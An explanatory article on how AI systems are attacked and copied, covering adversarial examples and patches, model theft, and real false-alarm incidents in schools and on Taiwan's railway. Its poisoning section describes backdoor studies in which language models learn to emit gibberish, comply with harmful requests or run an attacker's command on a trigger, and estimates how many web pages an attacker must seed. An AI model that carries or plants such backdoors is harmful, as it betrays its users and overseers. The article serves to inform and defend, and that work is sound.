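# Hacking of AI Systems in Trains, Aircraft and Courts, and the Piracy of Deployed Models

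## How AI systems are attacked and copied

Attacks on artificial intelligence (AI) systems fall into two broad groups. In one, an attacker makes the system give a wrong output, so that a car's camera system mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign or a spam filter blocks legitimate mail. In the other, someone copies or runs the system without the owner's permission. Some of the methods are possible only because of how machine learning works, but many are ordinary computer intrusions.

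### What a trained model is

A trained model learns its behavior from examples, whereas programmers write a conventional program rule by rule. The developer chooses a design, which is a fixed sequence of calculations with thousands or billions of blanks, and a training program fills the blanks with numbers called weights. The training program runs an example through the calculations, compares the result with the correct answer, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and goes on to the next example. According to *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a survey from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the developer repeats the training until the model performs well enough, then checks it on test data that must be independent of the training data.

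After that the weights normally stay fixed. The computer combines a new input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a radar track, with the weights to produce an output, such as a label, a score or the next word of a text. Engineers call this step inference. It needs only the weights and the design, so anyone who has both can run the model without the training data or the owner's knowledge.

It is harder to say what the weights contain. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 policy report from Harvard's Belfer Center, uses the example of a stop sign. A model trained on many photographs of stop signs learns patterns of pixels, such as large areas of red and the shapes of four letters, and checks each new image for those patterns. It has no concept of a sign, so a few pieces of tape that no driver would notice can disturb the pattern and change the model's answer. An engineer cannot open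 the model and find the faulty rule, because people can rarely work out from the weights why the model produced a given output.

What an attacker can do depends on how much of the system they can see. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can work out on their own computer how the model will respond to any input. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and look at the outputs, as any customer of an online service can. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines white-box access more strictly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. It also describes a range of grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the design but lacks the weights. It describes black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks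 mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. That is reasonable while the weights stay secret. A thief who copies the weights gains white-box access to the model and can use it to prepare attacks on every device that runs the same model.

### Three security goals

Computer security specialists judge a system by three goals. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can access the data. Integrity means that the data are complete, correct and free of tampering. Availability means that users can rely on the service when they need it. Berghoff and colleagues give an AI example of a failure to meet each goal: an attacker uncovers the training data behind a medical model, makes a model produce a specific wrong output, or causes a spam filter to block legitimate messages.

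The spam filter is an odd example of lost availability, since it still runs but is wrong so often that it gets in the way of the mail. Berghoff and colleagues concede that most of what AI researchers call attacks on availability are large-scale failures of integrity. Vassilev and colleagues also list a kind closer to the ordinary meaning of lost availability, in which an attacker's queries drive up a model's energy use or response time. They write "privacy" where older security texts have "confidentiality", and they use it for the secrecy of the weights as well as of the training data. For generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, slides from NIST add misuse, in which someone deliberately gets round the owner's restrictions on the system's use.

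Sorted by the goal that fails, the main attacks line up like this:

| What the attacker does | Goal that fails |
|---|---|
| Breaks into the software, network or radio link around the model and alters what goes in or comes out | Integrity |
| Presents an input made to mislead the model | Integrity |
| Plants material in the training data | Integrity |
| Overloads the system, or causes so many false alarms that operators switch it off | Availability |
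| Rebuilds the model from its answers | Confidentiality |
| Takes the model file from a phone, vehicle or machine | Confidentiality |
| Steals the weights from a server | Confidentiality |
| Runs the model through someone else's account | Confidentiality (of the account key) |

The last row fits badly. The weights stay secret throughout, and what leaks is a password or a key.

### Three routes to a wrong decision

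An attacker can cause a wrong decision without exploiting the model's mathematics. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, starts from the premise that a deployed model is one software component among sensors, data stores and other programs. Someone who breaks into any of these can change the input before it reaches the model, change the output afterwards, or edit the weights. If the system takes instructions by radio, a forged message may be enough.

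Attackers can also compromise AI systems through the files and libraries that developers download. Smith and Ingram recount how, in late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, and the installation tool fetched the malicious version by default. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Loading these models could run an attacker's code on the user's computer. The malicious PyTorch package stole user data but did not change models' decisions. However, code that can read a user's files can often alter them too, including the files that store models.

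The other two routes, misleading inputs and data poisoning, are specific to machine learning. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model misreads it. A prompt injection is text, placed in material that a language model reads, which the model follows as an instruction. An attacker can use either of these misleading inputs without breaking into the system. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants material in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves.

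The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), an assessment for the UK government, classes a weakness as an AI vulnerability if it exists only because the system contains AI. A weakness that would remain with the AI removed is classed as a software vulnerability. The distinction is useful because software vulnerabilities have known repairs, such as a patch, a signature on the file or encryption on the radio link, and AI vulnerabilities mostly do not.

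Sources disagree on whether attacks on the AI itself or ordinary network intrusions deserve more worry. The Belfer Center stresses that AI attacks need no hacking of the target and exploit limits of the algorithms that nobody can currently patch. Smith and Ingram argue that attacks which work in academic papers may fail in real conditions, and that ordinary intrusion is often a more practical way to get the same result, "assuming cyber access". Most of the disagreement depends on that condition. An intruder already inside the network has little reason to design a sticker that fools the AI, while someone on the street without network access has no other option. Records of real attacks do not settle the question yet. The UK assessment gathered 23 case studies, but it reported a shortage of suitable cases and had to include theoretical demonstrations alongside real incidents.

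### Data poisoning and the 250-document study

Poisoning can make a model worse at everything, which its developer would probably notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the input. Berghoff and colleagues illustrate this with a model that classifies plain stop signs and speed limit signs correctly but classifies a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit of 100. The model passes the usual tests because the test data contain no sticky notes.

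Developers first train large language models on enormous amounts of public web text (pretraining), then on smaller, more carefully chosen material that makes them follow instructions and refuse harmful requests (post-training). Anyone can publish on the web, so an attacker could plant text in the pretraining data. Researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption the amount an attacker must control grows with the model and soon becomes unrealistic.

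In October 2025 a team from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights), usually on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, of text per parameter. Into this text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of clean text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

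One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 worked at all four model sizes, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The team measured success by perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a visible collapse into nonsense. Every size ended above 200. "Near-constant" describes the 500-document runs better than the 250-document ones. In Anthropic's published charts for the 250-document runs, the smallest model is at about 240 and the others are at roughly 400 or more, so the smallest model was, if anything, the least affected.

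The team also found that in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training given to a finished model, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the success rate.

The study has considerable limits. In the models trained from scratch, the backdoor only triggered gibberish, which is easy to measure and does little harm. The models were small compared with the leading commercial ones. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training, though in a side experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened one.

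Later work has filled some of these gaps. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour, running an attacker's command on the user's computer, in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and it survived a full and clean post-training. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts with one trigger, and on 10.5% with another. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, using the weaker trigger, the rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4% in a single training run. That is ten times the number of documents in the 2025 study for a much weaker effect, so the figure of 250 probably applies only to simple behaviours measured before post-training. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) gives another reason for caution, since it found that sensitivity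 to poison varied with the progress of training as well as with model size.

A few poisoned examples seem to have a large effect during fine-tuning. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested twelve models of 2 to 32 billion parameters and found that ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, produced the planted behaviour in 38.8% of attempts on average, with no consistent link to model size.

The attacker must also get the documents into the training set, which Anthropic regards as the real obstacle. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds of doing this with comments under web pages by simulating the insertions on stored copies. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers apply. An attempt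 on a given page would therefore succeed about 0.13% of the time. To land 250 documents, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which is laborious but feasible with automated posting.

Graf and colleagues also found that post-training weakened the effect more in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models retained the backdoor better. The first study planted a preference between two companies and the second planted a command. They also used models of different sizes, and nobody has reconciled the results.

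Images can be cheap to poison too. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the price of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, at about $60. These examples all concern data from the open web. Berghoff and colleagues point out that developers who collect their own data have more control over it, which can make poisoning much harder if they also check the people and programs that label it.

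### Four routes to a copy

Model extraction is the slowest way to copy a model. The attacker sends inputs, records the outputs, and uses them to reconstruct all or part of the model, which requires only black-box access. This is often done by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is legitimate with the owner's permission and disputed without it. The copy imitates the original's behaviour but usually has different weights.

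Some models are stored on the user's own phone, vehicle or machine, where an attacker can look for the model file. A successful copy has the same weights as the model on that device, but it may be worse than the version the developer keeps, because developers shrink models to fit small hardware. Smith and Ingram describe the usual method, which stores each weight less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 32, and slightly reduces accuracy.

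The full version of a model normally stays on the servers of the developer or a hosting company, so an attacker has to break in or get help from an insider to steal it. The thief then has an exact copy to run, alter and pass on, and the owner cannot recall it.

An attacker with a stolen password or key can use a model without copying it. The attacker sends requests under another customer's name, and the customer or the provider pays for them. This ends when one of them notices and cancels the access. None of the other routes can be ended as easily, because a copy keeps working after the owner cuts off access.

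### Four questions about stakes

The same technical failure can be a nuisance in one place and kill people in another. How much harm a successful attack does depends mainly on four questions.

A person who reads an AI system's suggestion may catch an absurd one if they have the time and the habit of checking. If the output goes straight to a brake or a control surface, only other equipment can check it.

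To catch an AI system's error, someone has to check the output before it is acted on. There is no time for a second opinion when the action follows within a second, but there is plenty when the hearing is a month away.

Errors caused by attacks on AI systems differ in whether they can be undone. A wrong caption can be deleted with a click and a stopped vehicle can start again, but a collision can't be reversed. A night in a cell falls in between, because the person can be released but can't get the night back. The same distinction applies to copying, since an owner can cancel a stolen key but not stolen weights.

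According to the Belfer Center, attackers aim to cause damage, to hide something from a system that would otherwise detect it, or to make operators lose faith in a system until they turn it off. In its example of the third aim, a security camera raises the alarm at every stray cat until someone disconnects it, and a real intruder can then walk past. People who copy models mostly want a product to use or sell without paying to train it. The more an attacker stands to gain, the more effort a defender should expect. An attack that takes months of skilled work and earns the attacker nothing may never be used outside the laboratory, even if it succeeds there every time.

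## Image recognition and why errors there usually cost less

Most research on misleading inputs concerns image recognition, in which a model labels what a picture shows. A wrong label often does little harm, because people mostly use these models to sort and search pictures. But the same models also help identify suspects and spot weapons, where a wrong label can do serious harm.

### The fast gradient sign method

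A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. For an altered picture to count as an adversarial example, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) also requires that a person still give it the same label as the original, and that the two differ by less than a set threshold in the features the person perceives. Nobody can measure this difference directly, so researchers use a substitute, usually a limit on how far any one pixel may change, written as ε (epsilon).

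Christian Szegedy and others had already found that slightly altered pictures could mislead deep neural networks, but their way of making such pictures took a lot of computing. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced it to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original picture and x' the altered one. L is the loss, a number that is high when the model's answer is far from the correct one. The gradient ∇L gives, for each pixel, how quickly the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights and lower the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only whether each gradient value is positive or negative, so every pixel gets brighter or darker by the same small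 amount ε. To force a particular wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes.

The best-known result involves a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel value by at most 0.007 (ε), about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The photograph looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, the network they tested, now labelled it a gibbon.

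When the method was applied to a whole test set of handwritten digits, with an ε of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, one network misread 89.4% of the altered images. A change that large is visible, though people can still read the digits. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%, so an operator who watched for low confidence would have had no warning.

### Why many tiny changes add up

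Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for a simpler reason than the complexity researchers had suspected. In their account, even a linear classifier, which only multiplies and adds, has the same weakness if its input has enough dimensions.

Suppose a classifier multiplies the brightness of four pixels by the weights 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, then adds the results. It labels the picture "panda" if the total is above zero and "gibbon" if it is below. A picture with brightness values of 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.15, so the label is "panda". An attacker who can change each pixel's brightness by 0.01 darkens the two pixels with positive weights and brightens the two with negative weights. Each change lowers the total by 0.005, so it falls by 0.02 to 0.13 and the label is still "panda".

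Suppose the classifier instead takes 10,000 pixels, with weights of the same size, and the picture scores 20. The attacker again changes each pixel by 0.01, which takes 0.005 off the score per pixel. Over 10,000 pixels the score falls by 50, to −30, and the label becomes "gibbon". In general the score moves by ε × m × n, where ε is the change to each pixel, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels, so the same small change per pixel has a larger effect on a larger picture.

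Random speckle of the same strength would barely affect the score. About half the changes would raise it and half would lower it, typically leaving a net difference of about 0.5 in this example. The attack's effect is a hundred times larger because all its changes move the score in the same direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of altered ones.

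Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. The one-step attack treats the loss as if it rose in a straight line, and its success is the main evidence that the argument applies to deep networks too. Goodfellow and colleagues also used the argument to explain why separately trained models often misread the same altered picture. An attacker without the weights can therefore prepare the attack on a copied model.

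The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. This cut the digit network's error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left the rate between 86% and 91%, as expected if noise hardly changes the score.

### Adversarial patches

The panda attack requires control over every pixel of a particular picture, which someone standing in front of a camera does not have. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see. It described a printed sticker that an attacker could place anywhere in a scene to produce a chosen label.

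To make the patch, a program pastes it into a training picture at a random position, size and angle, measures the probability the model assigns to the target label, and adjusts the patch's pixels to raise that probability. It repeats this over many pictures and placements, looking for the patch p that maximises the average of log Pr(target | A(p, x, l, t)), where A pastes p into picture x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation. Because the average covers many scenes, the finished patch does not depend on any one background, and its maker need not know where someone will use it.

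In the demonstration, a network called VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues suggest that the sticker works because such a network must give one label to a picture that may contain several things, so it learns to pick the most conspicuous one. They therefore expected a system that labels each object separately to report a toaster and still find the banana.

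Brown and colleagues also tested the patch against models they had not used to design it. A patch trained on four networks could fool a fifth, and it did much better than a picture of a real toaster, but it had to be larger than a patch made for a known model. The printed patch worked against a commercial phone app only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They had not optimised its colours for printing, which may explain some of the difference.

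Since then the number of physical attacks has grown. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list more than 60, including patterned clothing that hides people from detectors, light projected onto signs, and sound that disturbs a camera.

### How robust image models are now

Image models still have no reliable defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same set of attacks. The newest of these models date from 2024. The most robust model for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, correctly labels 93.6% of ordinary pictures and 75.28% of attacked ones when the attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more categories, average accuracy under attack is 46.69%, even with the limit halved to 4/255. *Auto-ART*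 (2026) still used a 2023 model, with 70.69% accuracy under attack, as its state-of-the-art example for CIFAR-10.

Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary pictures, when nobody is attacking them. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model gets 99.5% right, and the most robust one makes about thirteen times as many mistakes. Some of that difference comes from the two models' different designs. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet models with undefended versions of the same design, the robust ones were on average 8.52 percentage points less accurate.

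Models that handle both pictures and text, such as those behind commercial chatbots, are also vulnerable, but to very different degrees. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), attacks that aimed for a particular wrong description succeeded more than 45% of the time against Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, a small model, and only about 2% of the time against Phi-3.5-Vision. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) used an existing attack that alters a picture and its caption together, then asked the model whether the two matched. The attack succeeded about 69% of the time against two small GPT-4.1 models, and 33% and 47% of the time against two small GPT-5 models. The newer models did better, but even a 33% failure rate is high.

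*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT, Gemini and Claude models, used through their ordinary browser pages, describing an altered panda as a dog. These are selected examples, so they show that the attack can work but not how often it does. A similar trick still works on much more capable systems twelve years after the original panda example.

### The argument that errors in image recognition matter less

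Image recognition models may still be easy to fool, but people use them freely. The usual explanation is that most uses are harmless. When a photo app files a picture of a dog under "cats", the owner can see the mistake and correct it in a few seconds, and nobody profits from causing it. Similarly, an image search user who gets one wrong picture among twenty looks at the next.

The expected harm in a year is the number of pictures, times the error rate, times the share of errors that nobody catches before they do harm, times the harm from each such error. The table compares a photo album with a camera on the front of a train. All the numbers are invented, and the error rate is the same for both so that any difference in harm comes from the other factors.

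| Invented figures | Photo album | Train's front camera |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures read in a year | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Error rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Errors in a year | 100 | 100 |
| Share of errors that do harm | All | 1 in 100 |
| Cost of each harmful error | €0.10 of the owner's time | €5,000,000 |
| Expected harm in a year | €10 | €5,000,000 |

An equally accurate model does 500,000 times as much harm in the train, even though the train's other equipment, its driver or the next picture makes 99 out of 100 errors harmless.

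The table assumes that errors occur at random, but an attacker chooses when and where they occur. If an attack works half the time, one attempt has an expected cost of five cents for the album and €25,000 for the train. If the railway adds a second safety system, so that only 1 error in 10,000 does harm, the expected cost for the train drops to €250, even though the image model is no more robust.

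The same reasoning suggests that the owner of a photo album should not use a robust model. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a comparison in which one defended model was worth choosing only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Very few photo albums are attacked that often, and the robust model would make more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

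### What real attackers do

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that someone would have reason to attack with changes too small to see, and found no convincing example. In most cases the attacker had an easier way. A person who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model. A driver who wants to avoid camera fines can spray the number plate with a coating that overexposes the photograph. This works better than misleading only the software, because a human reviewer can't read the plate either.

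Gilmer and colleagues found attackers who fool image models, but these attackers make large, obvious changes. Pirates who stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers do not mind. Spammers put their advertisements into images designed from scratch. Defences against tiny changes offer little protection against large ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then known for handwritten digits by drawing a line across each image at a random angle. It took a median of six tries to produce an error.

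The paper argues that a defence which increases ordinary errors should count as making a system less secure, since an attacker can submit normal pictures until one fails. One of its authors, Ian Goodfellow, who also wrote the panda paper, disagreed with part of the argument in a separate passage. He wrote that the number of errors is often the wrong measure, and that it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. An attacker gains much more from a method that works every time than from a rare mistake that nobody can predict.

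In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), researchers from universities and from companies including Meta and Norton compared academic work with practice and similarly concluded that actual attackers "use simple tactics". According to the summary in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients to craft a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which also concerns software that watches networks for intruders, still relies on that conclusion.

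This supports only part of the lower-stakes argument. It is good evidence that the fast gradient sign method and its successors have rarely been used outside the laboratory, although a successful attack of this kind might go unnoticed. It does not show that errors in image recognition are harmless, because the spammers and pirates succeed by simpler means.

### Uses where an error is costly

Face recognition meets none of the conditions that make a photo album safe. If police search a database for a face from a security video and the software returns the wrong person, they may arrest someone innocent. Officers can check the match, but a quick look may not reveal the mistake, because the software has picked the most similar face it could find. Thieves have an obvious motive to fool the face recognition that protects phones and bank accounts. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a thief who wants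 to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face. The thief can show the camera anything and doesn't need to keep the change small or inconspicuous. People had already demonstrated such attacks on the iPhone X. If a bank accepts the same kind of check, the thief may also get the owner's money.

A misread medical scan can be hard to notice. If the software wrongly marks a scan as clear, the patient may go home and return when the disease is more advanced, and correcting the error then cannot undo the delay in treatment. A doctor who reads every scan independently would catch many such errors, but the hospital may have bought the software to save the doctor that time.

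A false alarm at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, shows how much harm an image error can do without any attacker. The county's schools use Omnilert's system to search pictures from 7,000 cameras for guns. On 20 October 2025 it flagged a bag of crisps held by Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends. According to the school system's timeline, published by the Baltimore Banner, the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 safety staff had looked at the picture and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and police arrived at 7:23. Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four teenagers to their knees and handcuffed them, according to a lawsuit the students brought in 2026 (IBTimes UK, *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*). The court has not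 yet ruled.

Human review is supposed to prevent this, and the county's reviewers did recognise the crisps within two minutes. The complaint says that Omnilert's monitoring team had already reviewed the picture and approved the alert. It also says that the principal opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation and forwarded a screenshot. Omnilert apologised to the students in a statement to WMAR-2 News for *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, and said that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. The weak point was the procedure, which allowed the picture to reach the police after the county's reviewers had rejected it.

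The system's error rate may have been quite low. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that it produces 12 false alarms a day in the county, which across 7,000 cameras is one per camera about every 19 months. But guns in schools are so rare that nearly all the alerts are still wrong. According to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, the lawsuit cites a state inspector general's report that put the share of false alerts above 99%.

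Baltimore City, a separate school district, has scanners from another company, Evolv, at the entrances to 27 high schools. School leaders said in CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* that about 30% of the 14,000 entries each morning set off an alert, nearly always because of things like laptops and drink cans. That is more than 4,000 alerts a day, hundreds of times the number in the county. But staff presumably respond to an alert at a school door by checking the student's bag, so most of those errors delay a student by a minute.

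The stakes therefore depend far more on how a system is used than on the technique behind it. It is fair to call image recognition low-risk in photo albums, but not in cameras that can summon armed police. An attacker who wanted to send police to a school would not need an adversarial patch, since anything that looks like a gun on camera might be enough.

### How the EU AI Act ranks uses

European law takes the same approach. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a short list of practices, sets strict requirements for uses it calls high-risk, requires openness about some others, such as chatbots, and leaves most of the rest alone. General-purpose models have separate rules. Image recognition has no class of its own, and the same network could fall under several:

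| Use | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| Sorting a photo album | No specific requirements |
| Checking that a bank customer is who they claim to be | Outside the high-risk list for biometrics |
| Identifying people at a distance by their faces | High-risk |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
| Reading medical scans | High-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess the product |
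| Helping a judge to research or apply the law | High-risk |
| Safety equipment on trains and aircraft | Mainly left to rail and aviation law |

The second row shows that the Act ranks systems differently than an attacker would. A thief has more to gain from a bank log-in than from most of the high-risk uses. But the Act ranks biometric systems mainly by the threat they pose to people's rights, and that threat is smaller when a system confirms a customer's identity at the customer's own request.

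Article 15 requires developers to make high-risk systems accurate and robust enough for their purpose, and able to resist outsiders who try to change their outputs or performance. It names data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, and requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate". It sets no minimum score under attack. Requiring complete resistance would rule out every image model on the RobustBench leaderboard, so the article's effect depends largely on what regulators and standards bodies accept as appropriate.

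For courts, the high-risk class covers tools that help judges establish facts or apply the law, but not tools for purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from published judgments. Rail and aviation already have detailed safety laws, so Article 15 does not directly bind the makers of their safety equipment. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI under those laws.

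None of the high-risk requirements apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. Developers of tools for the listed uses, including tools for judges, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the deadline moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

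## Trains: false alarms by radio and cameras that can be fooled

At 11:23 p.m. on 5 April 2026, a false emergency alarm went out over the radio network of Taiwan's high-speed railway, and four trains braked to a halt. Prosecutors accuse a 23-year-old student, surnamed Lin, of sending it.

### The false alarm in Taiwan

Staff on the high-speed line carry handheld radios that can send a General Alarm, the most urgent message on the network. 吳 (2026), in *高鐵通訊系統遭入侵釀列車急煞 檢方起訴男大生求刑2年*, describes the events alleged in the indictment. Lin had a radio with the same settings as the railway's radios. He joined the network at Taoyuan station at 10:27 p.m. and sent the alarm almost an hour later from a bus near Taichung station. The control centre's computer automatically relayed it to nearby trains, whose drivers applied the emergency brakes by hand.

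The network accepted the radio because it had no way to verify whether a user was authorised, according to the report on the indictment in 聯合新聞網's *高鐵無線電系統遭入侵釀多班列車急煞 2駭客遭訴主嫌男大生求刑2年*. Prosecutors say that a 20-year-old friend, surnamed Chen, supplied both the radio and the settings. They describe a much easier break-in than the one the Taipei Times (2026) reported on 5 May, when investigators had found that Lin worked out the settings himself from intercepted signals and a legislator said he had cracked seven layers of verification. CPO Magazine's *Taiwanese Student Halts High-Speed Rail Trains Using Software-Defined Radio Equipment* adds that the railway had not changed the settings for 19 years, so anyone who learned them could keep using them.

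Accounts also differ on how many trains stopped. The operator, Taiwan High Speed Rail Corporation, said three in a statement reported by the Taipei Times (2026) on 1 May, while Focus Taiwan's *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains* (2026) says four. The difference is explained by the indictment, which says three of the trains were in service and the fourth was running empty. *Taiwan High-Speed Rail Emergency Braking Hack* (Paganini, 2026) says three trains stopped instantly and the fourth shortly afterwards.

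The reports also differ on how the alarm led the drivers to brake. According to CPO Magazine, staff received the alarm and told the drivers to brake, while according to the indictment, a computer passed it on automatically. In both accounts, the drivers braked manually.

The attack delayed four trains by a combined 48 minutes, an average of 12 minutes each. Normal service resumed at 11:43 p.m., 20 minutes after the alarm, although several reports say the disruption lasted 48 minutes or nearly an hour.

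The control centre checked the alarm only after the trains had stopped. Staff called the sender back, and the person who answered contradicted himself and ended the call. Staff then confirmed that none of the railway's own radios was missing, and the company went to the police the next day.

Prosecutors indicted both men on 7 October 2026. They charged Lin under the Railway Act with exploiting a flaw in a core railway system and endangering its operation, and asked for a two-year sentence. They charged Chen with helping Lin break in, but found no evidence that he knew Lin would send an alarm. According to the prosecutors, Lin acted out of curiosity about radio technology. His lawyers claim he pressed the button by accident while the radio was in his pocket. The court has not yet decided which account is true.

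By early May the company and Taiwan Railway, which runs the island's conventional lines, had begun reviewing the security of their radios. The transport ministry promised a report after a one-month review.

### Why the case matters for automated trains

In Taiwan, the computer that relayed the alarm followed a fixed rule and people applied the brakes, so the attack was not on an AI system. The weakness was an ordinary software vulnerability with a known fix, making the network check who is sending.

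The case still matters because an automated train depends on the same kind of message. It receives instructions by radio or from equipment beside the track on how far it may go, how fast, and when to stop. Better cameras will not help if it accepts a forged order. In Taiwan an automated train would probably have stopped as the drivers did, perhaps a second or two sooner, because the drivers' procedure required them to stop at once. A driver makes more difference when a false message orders the train to go. A driver who can see another train ahead can refuse to move, but a computer can keep the train still only if its designers gave it another way to detect that the track is occupied.

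Poland's railway has had the same problem as Taiwan's. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs told CPO Magazine that in 2023 an attacker sent a stop command over the analogue radio the Polish railway still used.

### Grades of automation and closed metros

Rail engineers describe how much of the driving a computer does by a grade of automation, or GoA:

| Grade | Who drives | Who deals with a problem on the track |
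|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | A driver, by sight | The driver |
| GoA 1 | A driver, with equipment that can brake if the train exceeds its limits | The driver |
| GoA 2 | A computer between stations, with a driver in the cab | The driver |
| GoA 3 | A computer, with a member of staff somewhere on board | The system, with help from staff |
| GoA 4 | A computer, with no staff needed on board | The system |

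The largest change is from GoA 2 to GoA 3, where nobody has to sit at the front and watch the line, so something else must make sure that the track is clear.

Driverless trains have run since the 1970s, mainly on lines where restricted access and platform doors allow the system to assume that the track is clear (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026, *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*). The signalling system keeps the trains apart. A train on a closed metro like this needs little or no image recognition, so an attacker has no camera model to fool.

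Driverless lines of this kind operate in Europe, Asia, Canada, Australia, South America and the Middle East, but the United States has fewer. Fortune's *The transit world is where innovation goes to die* (2026) describes an elevated driverless line in Honolulu and plans for automated lines in Washington and Los Angeles.

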